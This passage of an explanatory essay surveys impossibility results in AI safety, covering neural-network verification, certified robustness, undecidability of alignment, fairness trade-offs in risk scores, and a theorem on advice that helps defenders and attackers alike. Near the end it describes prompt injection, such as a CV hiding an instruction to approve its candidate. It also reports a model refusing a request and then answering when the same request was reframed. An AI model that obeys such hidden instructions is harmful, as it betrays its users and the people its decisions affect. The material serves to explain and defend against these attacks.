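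A better method uses the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when that is positive (the unit is then "active") and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and computers solve linear problems quickly. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases to check, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm is fast on all of them unless P = NP.

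This is a worst-case result, and Katz and colleagues' own algorithm often does much better. It looks for an input that violates the property without first fixing which units are active, and splits a unit into active and inactive cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a proof covers every input in a region, which testing cannot do.

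Faster methods calculate a range for each unit, much as the eBPF verifier does for each value. Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges prove only that the sum is at most 2, and a conservative tool does not certify the network. But the two units are never positive together. If the tool treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases, one unit is 0 in each, and the proof succeeds. Most of the strongest tools combine ranges and case splitting, including α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026.

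The competition gives an idea of how far exact checking reaches. In 2025 it ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and in 2026 it ranked 13 tools. The 2026 problems included the aircraft networks, several image classifiers and a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to pictures. Each problem is narrow, however, and might involve checking whether one picture keeps its label under all changes up to a given size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

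The competition's scoring discourages unsound answers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, gets none for failing to reach one, and loses 150 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues want this kind of penalty for language models. Here the confidence threshold is 93.75%, because answering raises a tool's expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than that.

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the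 tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the example no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof of the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that verdicts on inputs very close to the boundary still depend on the software and hardware that run the network. Some tools allow for rounding in their proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT is one of them.

### A classifier that is cheap to certify

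By 2019 exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) therefore replaces the network with a classifier that is much easier to certify. This smoothed classifier, g, can be built from any classifier f. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to the pixel values of each copy, applies f to each one, and returns the most common label.

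Suppose f labels at least a share p_A of the noisy copies "cat", and gives no other label to more than a share p_B. Then g returns "cat" for every picture within a distance R of the original, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

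We can see why this works by treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the original picture. When the attacker alters the picture, the whole cloud moves with it. We know only that f labels 99% of the original cloud "cat". In the worst case, the other 1% all lies behind a flat boundary in the direction of the attacker's move. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. Until the attacker has moved the centre that far, more than half of the cloud is still on the "cat" side, so "cat" still wins the vote.

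The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed if the two shares are all we know about f. On some pictures g may have a very small radius, or none, so the guarantee is consistent with the geometric proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable.

The table gives results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The second column counts only photographs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius.

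| Radius | Correct and certified | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but also destroys more of the picture, so accuracy falls.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. This took 110 seconds per photograph and left a chance of up to 0.1% that the certificate was wrong. Labelling a photograph without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no label for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker may also be able to prevent a photograph from being labelled, using a change smaller than R that brings the vote close enough to a tie.

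The certificate guarantees less than the word "robust" suggests. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 steps out of 255 to each of 1,000 pixel values. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 changes every value in a picture by up to 8/255, which can give a total length of about 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover it. Rotating a picture or covering part of it usually produces a much larger change. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog "cat", the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier will also label slightly changed versions of the picture "cat".

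### Certificates for language models

A language model that uses tools can fail in far more ways than an image classifier, and researchers have only begun to certify parts of such systems. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes 22 types of certificate, with proofs that a computer can check. One type concerns how much an edit to a text can change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the system. This certificate is sound, but it applies only if a certain inequality holds. In tests on a public collection of questions and passages, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. An attacker can choose to write short queries, so the certificate is often unavailable for the inputs where a designer most needs it.

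Of the 46 formal statements the project audited, 17 have proofs that depend on no axioms. The proofs of the other 29 depend on stated assumptions, some of them about cryptography or the reliability of a learned model or a human judge. With these assumptions listed, the designer knows what she still has to establish by other means.

### Does undecidability rule out verified alignment?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that no algorithm for certifying the safety of artificial general intelligence can always be correct, recognise every safe system and finish in a reasonable time, all at once. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the work of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

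A designer has to certify only the system she builds. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search can take too long to be practical. It remains undecidable whether a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations of hardware. He argues that this matters because a system that rewrites itself could end up in any configuration, so his case depends largely on self-modification.

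His main theorem on this subject is that, given a rule that turns each program into its next version, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe. This assumption is odd for a property such as never deleting files, but it isn't essential, because Rice's theorem gives the same result whenever the rule preserves the safety status of some programs but not others.

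A more restrictive assumption is that the rule depends only on what a program computes, so two programs with the same behaviour must have successors with the same behaviour. A system that edits its own code need not work like this. Most importantly, the theorem places no limits on what the rule may change. A designer can permit only certain kinds of change, or install a new version only if it comes with a proof the computer can check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself.

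The theorem doesn't support his stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe even if we know that the current one is. Suppose the rule replaces every program with one that never produces output. This rule satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, including the one that counts such a program as unsafe. The next version is then always unsafe, so an algorithm that always returns "unsafe" is correct. The conclusion may be true of other rules, but each would need its own proof.

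He also argues that an AI system that can fully audit another must be at least as expressive as the system it audits, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. Proof-carrying code avoids this regress because the checker can be far simpler than whatever produced the proof. He proves that a system can pass every round of testing and still misbehave on untested inputs. This warning about testing is sound, but it applies only to verifiers that observe behaviour on finitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues' algorithm reads the network's parameters instead, so it can establish a property for a whole region of inputs.

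Allowing a few errors can make a property checkable, depending on how the errors are measured. Suppose a system always halts, somebody can recognise its failures, and we care about the share of failures on inputs from a fixed distribution. If it handles 3,000 random inputs from that distribution without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 0.1%. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, "under general conditions", any impossibility result about perfect safety also holds when a small error rate is acceptable. This example shows that the claim can't be true of every kind of error rate. It is more plausible for a worst-case guarantee, because random tests may never include the input that an attacker would choose.

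### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and conclude that developers should build aligned ones from the start. They propose starting with a finite set of components that have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way is aligned, and infinitely many such systems exist. They also require each system to halt, for instance by limiting its number of steps.

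Guaranteeing that a program halts helps less than the title of their paper suggests. They write that this guarantee makes alignment and other properties decidable, but that is true only if the inputs are also bounded. Consider a program that takes a number n of any size, simulates another program M for n steps, and deletes the user's files if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when M never halts, so its safety is still undecidable. Image classifiers avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed size.

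Their most practical proposal avoids the problem by checking each output as it appears. A judge function takes the system's input and output, and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If it returns "false", the system substitutes a default output that the judge is known to accept. Suppose an AI agent may pay invoices of up to $100. The judge compares each proposed payment with the limit, and the default is to pay nothing. No single payment can then exceed $100, whatever model proposes it, even if nobody understands how the model works.

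But the guarantee covers only what the judge examines. Melo and colleagues warn that an agent calling a model in a loop can lose the guarantee even if each call is safe. In the example, a judge that looks at one payment at a time would approve fifty payments of $90 in a row.

The requirement that operations preserve the property is also harder to meet than it sounds. *CAGE* (2026) proves that two certificates can each be valid without implying a joint one. Suppose an agent may pay up to $100 from a business account and $80 from a personal one, and a tool reports a business account with an invoice of $75. The reported amount may be up to $15 too low, and the account type may be wrong. If only the amount is wrong, the invoice is at most $90, which is within the business limit. If only the type is wrong, $75 is within the personal limit. If both are wrong, the agent may pay $90 from a personal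 account, which exceeds the limit. The designer has to certify the two sources of error together, because separate certificates would miss this case.

### Writing the specification

A more basic objection is that the proofs start from a specification, and many learned systems have none. The judge for payments is easy to write because the limit is a number. Melo and colleagues assume that a computable judge of human values already exists, and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that engineers can make ordinary software extremely reliable because they have specifications and requirements for it. They consider the same reliability unlikely for machine-learning models, which people often use because nobody can write down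 what the program should do.

The aircraft networks are an exception because "far away" and "on a collision course" can be defined by distance, speed and direction. Nobody has a comparable definition of "a picture of a cat", so verifiers of image classifiers instead check that the label doesn't change when the picture changes slightly. This check can also be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a change within the usual limit sometimes turns a picture into one of something else, in which case the label should change.

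A developer can train a model to act as the judge, and Melo and colleagues cite filters of this kind that block harmful outputs from language models. But such a filter guarantees only that every output satisfies the trained judge. If the judge misses some harmful outputs, an attacker can search for them, even if the developer has proved that the filter works as designed.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees instead. They would estimate how often each learned component fails in its expected conditions, and work out what this implies for the whole system. Someone must still be able to recognise a failure, but doesn't have to define it by a formula in advance. The estimate also depends on conditions staying as expected, which is reasonable to assume for a machine that inspects factory parts but not for an agent that reads messages from strangers. The agent's designer can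 still prove a few narrow properties, such as a limit on total daily payments. She can't prove in the same way that it never misleads its user, because she has no formula for "misleads".

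## When several properties cannot hold together: fairness and helpfulness

Most of the proofs so far rule out a single property for a whole class of systems. In a joint impossibility, designers can achieve each property alone, and often any two together, but not all of them at once, so they have to choose which one to give up. The best-known example concerns the fairness of risk scores, and a more recent one concerns AI advice meant to help people defend themselves without helping their attackers.

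### Three rates that cannot all be equal

Many US courts use risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose a tool labels each defendant "high risk" or "low risk", and researchers later check who reoffended. In practice they count new arrests, since nobody observes every offence. Four numbers describe the results for a group of defendants:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
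- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.

It seems fair to require the same FPR, FNR and PPV for every group. People who behave in the same way would then run the same risk of a wrong label, and the label would mean the same thing for everyone. But the four numbers depend on one another. Reoffenders with a high-risk label make up a share p · (1 − FNR) of the group, and non-reoffenders with that label make up a share (1 − p) · FPR. By the definition of PPV, the second share is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the first:

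(1 − p) · FPR = p · (1 − FNR) · (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity that Chouldechova (2016) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or labels no reoffender high risk. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 350 of them high risk. Those 350 must make up 60% of everyone labeled high risk, so the tool also labels about 233 of the 500 non-reoffenders high risk, or 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the tool labels 210 of them high risk, along with 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or 20%.

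The designer can make any two of the three rates equal across the two groups and let the third differ. The table holds the second group's results fixed and shows the results that the identity then requires for the first group.

| Group | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 30% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Base rate 50%, with equal PPV and FNR | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| Base rate 50%, with equal FNR and FPR | 78% | 30% | 20% |
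| Base rate 50%, with equal PPV and FPR | 60% | 70% | 20% |

If error rates are equal across groups, the label means a 78% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other, so a judge who knows this has a reason to consider group membership. If positive predictive value and false positive rate are equal instead, the tool misses 70% of the reoffenders in the first group.

### The dispute over COMPAS

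In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. As Green (2021) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Black defendants who were not arrested again within two years were 1.9 times as likely as comparable white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and several academics replied that a given score corresponded to about the same probability of reoffending for both races.

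Both sides had their figures right. The first three rows below come from Chouldechova, and the last follows from them by her identity.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 62% | 59% |

Because the base rates differed so much and the positive predictive values were nearly equal, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable. Even if both groups had had a positive predictive value of 61% and a false-negative rate of 38%, their false-positive rates would have been about 41% and 25%.

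Chouldechova also calculated that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for non-reoffenders differs between the two groups by that amount multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If the label adds 60 days in jail, Black non-reoffenders would spend an average of 60 × 0.22, or about 13, more days in jail than white ones. Worse criminal records don't explain the whole gap, which remained considerable among people charged with minor offences who had few prior offences.

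Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 40%, 40% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
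- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its reoffenders. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

(1 − p)x + py = p

with its own base rate. For base rates of 50% and 30%, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Their only common solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the tool predicts everyone's behaviour with certainty and is always right. If the base rates are equal, the two equations coincide and other solutions exist. For instance, a tool could give everybody the base rate as their score, which would satisfy all three conditions but be useless.

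Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a court can't escape it by replacing the algorithm with a human judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of the exceptions, but they don't specify how close in their statement of the result.

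### Is every criterion a requirement of fairness?

One response is to deny that fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical criteria and uses an example about coin flips to argue that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction.

In a version with simple numbers, forty people each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. We assign the people to two rooms at random. By luck, room 1 gets ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, and room 2 gets ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. A predictor reports each coin's chance as its score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no predictor could do better. The expected base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms, yet the predictor wrongly predicts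 heads for 10% of the coins that land tails in room 1 and 40% of those in room 2. Since it treats nobody unfairly, equal error rates can't be a necessary condition for fairness.

The example also shows a mistake in Chouldechova's 2016 paper, which treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration. The coin scores are perfectly calibrated, but a prediction of heads is right 90% of the time in room 1 and 60% of the time in room 2. The mathematical identity in her paper doesn't depend on this step.

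In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins, because a defendant's score comes from the behaviour of other people who resemble him. The objection is serious because the makers of a risk score choose which questions to ask, whereas nobody can learn more about a coin than its chance of landing heads. If their questions predict behaviour less well for one group, the makers are partly responsible for the extra errors in that group. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but denies that they constitute it.

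Much of the disagreement is about what justifies treating people differently. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If only actually reoffending justifies detention, non-reoffenders of both races should have the same chance of release, which means equal false-positive rates. If the risk that a court can know in advance is enough, a single risk threshold for everyone satisfies the principle.

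Hedden's answer removes the conflict, since a calibrated score is always available, but calibration alone guarantees little. A tool that gives all defendants the base rate of their racial group is perfectly calibrated, even though it scores them by race alone. Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. Sharad Goel, who studies algorithms in public policy, says in a talk abstract on the blog page *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration offers little guarantee of equitable decisions, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

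### Relaxing the criteria

A designer who thinks all the criteria matter can ask for less of each. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and required only one of the two balance conditions. They assumed the designer already had the best calibrated tool for each group.

Suppose the average score of non-reoffenders is 24% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 15% in a group with a base rate of 30%. Since nobody can lower the first average, the designer has to raise the second to match. She picks 60% of the second group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 30%. The average for non-reoffenders becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%. The scores are still calibrated, because 30% of the people picked at random reoffend.

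But the first group gains nothing from this, and the second group's scores become much less informative. The gap between the groups' average scores for reoffenders also widens. Calibration implies that this average is 76% in the first group, while in the second it falls from 65% to 44%. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method can meet the condition with fewer errors. They expected most practitioners to object to random withholding, especially in medicine or criminal justice.

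Even this method fails on the COMPAS data, because giving every white defendant the group's base rate as a score would still leave white non-reoffenders with a lower average score than Black non-reoffenders. Of the three datasets they tried, only the one on heart disease allowed both calibration and an equal-cost condition with little loss. They concluded that pursuing a single goal may be better, and that the most useful improvement for COMPAS would be better predictions for the group with more errors.

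In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic because they relax all the criteria a little instead of dropping one. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that a difference of 5 percentage points is often acceptable.

Chouldechova's identity shows when such a margin is enough. The table again uses base rates of 30% and 50%. It sets the second group's PPV and FNR 5 points above the first group's, which makes the second group's false-positive rate as low as the margin allows.

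| PPV and FNR in the 30% group | FPR in the 30% group | Lowest FPR in the 50% group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 15.0 points |
| 80% and 30% | 7.5% | 11.5% | 4.0 points |
| 60% and 80% | 5.7% | 8.1% | 2.4 points |

The original tool misses the margin by 10 points. A more accurate tool meets it, and so does a tool that labels far fewer people high risk. In their own calculations, Bell and colleagues likewise found that approximate fairness becomes easier when predictions are more accurate, when base rates are closer together or nearer 50%, and often when a programme can select only a few people.

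They also tested the idea on five real datasets, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, a program tried to select a set of people so that 30% of the selections were mistakes and all three rates differed between groups by at most a small margin. It failed at every selection size for only three combinations. One of these involved a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. For a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, the program succeeded only when it selected between 5% and 10% of the people.

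However, the program was given the outcomes, so it could choose the right mixture of correct selections and mistakes. A court doesn't know who will reoffend. Bell and colleagues showed that a suitable selection exists, but acknowledge that finding a model that makes it remains an open problem. A margin in percentage points can also allow a large ratio between two groups' rates. False-positive rates of 1% and 5% would pass, though people in one group would be five times as likely to be wrongly labelled.

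### Changing the decision that follows

Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers examine the decision in isolation. He recommends reducing the differences between groups before the decision, for example through better access to education and housing, and reducing the harm that follows from a high score. Some jurisdictions have stopped detaining people charged with minor or non-violent offences before trial, and according to Green they saw no increase in reoffending. Others give defendants judged high-risk practical support instead of jailing them.

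Under Chouldechova's formula for penalties, reducing the extra jail time for a high-risk label from 60 days to 5 cuts the average difference between Black and white non-reoffenders from about 13 days to about 1, without any change to the score. If the label leads to help instead of jail time, a false positive may be a benefit, and the people with the most reason to complain are those who needed help and didn't get it.

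Green concedes that the mathematical incompatibility remains as long as base rates differ, but his proposal lowers the stakes of choosing between criteria. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several ways of requiring a resource to be equally effective for all groups are also incompatible. A court that uses scores to distribute places in a support programme may therefore face a similar choice. The people who build a risk score also usually can't change detention policy or housing, and judges have to decide current cases under existing rules.

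In the meantime, somebody has to choose a criterion, and the best guide is how the score will be used. If a high score leads to punishment, a false positive harms an innocent person, which is a strong reason to equalise false-positive rates. If it leads to help, equal false-negative rates matter more, as Bell and colleagues note. If a judge weighs the score against other evidence, calibration is hard to give up, because without it the same score means different things for different groups. The law may also narrow the choice. Green reports that US antidiscrimination law would generally bar attempts to replace calibration-type criteria with other measures.

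### Advice that anyone can read

The second joint impossibility concerns AI systems that give advice without knowing who is asking. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked what strategies to expect. The model listed several, with examples, although someone who wants to make a coworker unhappy could send the same message.

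This doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable, since a cleverer answer might help only sincere users. To find out, Mattsson and colleagues modelled the situation as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A defender and an attacker each choose a strategy, which may involve acting at random with certain probabilities. Both know the payoffs but may be unable to calculate their best strategies. An AI system with unlimited computing power gives advice. There are three conditions:

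- Maximal helpfulness: in every game of the class, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still can't compute his best strategy.
- No situational awareness: the AI system can't tell the players apart, so both get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

Mattsson and colleagues proved that these conditions can't all hold if the attacker can compute anything the defender can and also solve systems of linear equations. Any two can hold together, as long as the attacker can't find his best strategy without help. The AI system can advise the defender privately, advise everyone publicly, or say nothing.

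A small game illustrates the proof. A guard can protect one of two warehouses, and a raid on an unguarded one causes a loss of 1 at the north warehouse or 3 at the south. The AI system advises her to guard the north with probability 1/4 and the south with probability 3/4, which makes the average loss 3/4 whichever warehouse the attacker raids. The attacker reads the same advice and sees that both targets are equally good against it, so his own best strategy uses both. He must raid the north with a probability q such that the guard can't gain by favouring either warehouse. Her average loss is 3(1 − q) if she guards the north and q if she guards the south. Setting these equal gives q = 3/4.

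The attacker doesn't need the advice in such a small game. With thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which to use, and the defender's strategy reveals which ones. The attacker then only has to solve linear equations. This works for almost all zero-sum games, and the exceptions involve coincidental ties.

The theorem describes a real effect of advice only if finding the best strategy is harder than solving linear equations. Computer scientists believe it is but haven't proved it, and any gap is modest, because ordinary computers can solve large zero-sum games in a reasonable time. Mattsson and colleagues therefore give a second example with a bigger gap. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and her best strategy depends on whether she can form two equally strong teams. She can with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, but there is no known fast way to check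 this for long lists of large numbers. The attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time if an even split exists, and half the time otherwise. He can learn whether one exists from advice that gives the defender her best strategy.

However, the theorem measures harm by what the attacker can compute, not by what the defender loses. A defender who follows her best strategy limits her average loss, whatever the attacker knows. The guard in the warehouse game loses at most 3/4 on average, even against an attacker who has read her instructions. The attacker's new knowledge mainly threatens defenders who never ask for advice or don't follow it.

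### Information that helps only one side

The players in the warehouse game lack computing power. Mattsson and colleagues also studied players who lack information, which makes it possible to measure how much advice is worth.

A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, each gets 1/2, whether or not the treasure is there. Without advice, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If only she is told where the treasure is, she always finds it. She gets 1/2 if the attacker also guesses right, which happens half the time, and 1 otherwise, so her average is 3/4. If the advice is public, both go to the right place and she gets 1/2. No public message can help her in this game, because any information is equally useful to both players.

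Other games contain information that only one player can use. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. In A and B, the defender gets 1 if she makes the right choice and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's choice makes no difference. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and the defender gets 0 if he chooses correctly and 1 otherwise. The AI system receives the situation as input and publishes all, some or none of that information.

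| Public message | Defender's payoff in A or B | Defender's payoff in C or D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The exact situation | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The exact situation in A and B, but only "C or D" otherwise | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Partial disclosure gives the defender all the information she can use without giving the attacker any that he can use. Claude attempted something similar when Mattsson and colleagues asked it for an answer that would help only a sincere user. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which is of little use to a bully. But a designer can't count on finding such a disclosure. None exists in the treasure game, and even when useful partial disclosures exist, calculating the best one can be intractable.

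An AI system designed only to help the defender can also make her worse off when the game isn't zero-sum. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI system, he makes a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. An AI system that can prove her strength will do so whenever she is strong, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. But when the system reveals nothing, the attacker now knows she is weak and makes a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI system could avoid this by committing in advance never to reveal anything, but the model assumes it can't.

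### Weakening one condition at a time

Mattsson and colleagues use their theorem to list what a designer could give up. She can first try to tell defenders from attackers. AI companies already do this when they initially offer a new model only to approved organisations. An AI system could also ask follow-up questions, such as what the coworker has said so far and how it felt, or encrypt its advice so that only a known defender can read it. The theorem assumes that the system can't distinguish the players, so it no longer applies if these methods work.

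But an attacker can invent a story about his coworker, or behave well for weeks to gain trust, and he has a reason to do so whenever the advice is worth the effort. Vetting therefore works best when it relies on something hard to fake, such as proof that the user runs the hospital network she wants to protect. It also requires honest users to give the company more information, and someone with a good reason to ask but no credentials may get no answer.

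The designer can instead make the advice less exact, so that the defender gets a fairly good strategy and the attacker can't calculate his best one. The system is then no longer as helpful as it could be. Mattsson and colleagues doubt that companies will accept this willingly, because customers pay for useful answers and the usual training methods reward them. Deliberately giving poor answers could also amount to manipulating the user. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that this loss of helpfulness, a "safety tax", might be acceptable in favourable economic and political circumstances.

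If she gives up non-maximal harmfulness, she publishes the full advice and accepts that attackers will read it. This is most reasonable when defenders can act on the advice quickly, as with instructions for fixing a security hole in software that updates itself. If many users won't install the fix for months, the same instructions could show attackers where to attack.

Mattsson and colleagues have doubts about the model. They chose zero-sum games because they allow exact definitions of "helpful" and "harmful", not because they think most real interactions are zero-sum. Their main theorem also assumes an AI system with unlimited computing power and a single exchange, whereas real systems make mistakes and often see a long conversation. They question whether computational difficulty is the right measure of harm. They also point out that good advice could let a defender sabotage the attacker,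 which would reverse their roles.

The model also has only one attacker and one defender, so it can't represent how common each is. If a system had information that nearly everyone asking about workplace bullying was a victim, it would have some situational awareness, even if it couldn't identify any particular user. A designer could then use that information to compare the total benefit of an answer with the total harm. The theorem rules out advice that helps every defender fully while withholding something from attackers, but it doesn't show that answering does more harm than good.

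## Accepting the limit: what it commits a designer to

A designer who publishes full security advice, knowing that attackers will read it too, has accepted a limit. She concedes that the property she wanted will sometimes fail, but unlike someone who gives up, she plans for the failures. The table lists what accepting a limit can require of a designer and the evidence she needs for each task.

| Task | Evidence it needs |
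|---|---|
| State the residual risk, meaning the chance and size of the harm that remains after all safeguards | Failure rates under determined attack, and an estimate of the largest possible loss |
| Limit what a failure can do | A proof or inspection of the parts that must hold even when the model fails |
| Watch for failures | Records of what the system does, and drills in which staff notice planted failures in time |
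| Narrow the use | Tests in the narrower use, and controls that keep people within it |
| Withhold the system | An estimate that the remaining risk is more than the people exposed to it should have to tolerate |

The main current example is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in text that its user only wanted it to read.

### Text that a model mistakes for orders

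Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve him. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025. The danger is greater when the model controls an agent that can send email or spend money.

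Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website builds a database command partly from what a visitor types, the visitor can type a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together, as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can train models to prioritize the user's instructions, mark the untrusted text, or add a detector, but David C points out that these are all attempts to impose a distinction that doesn't exist in the underlying technology. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

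Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the risk to Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

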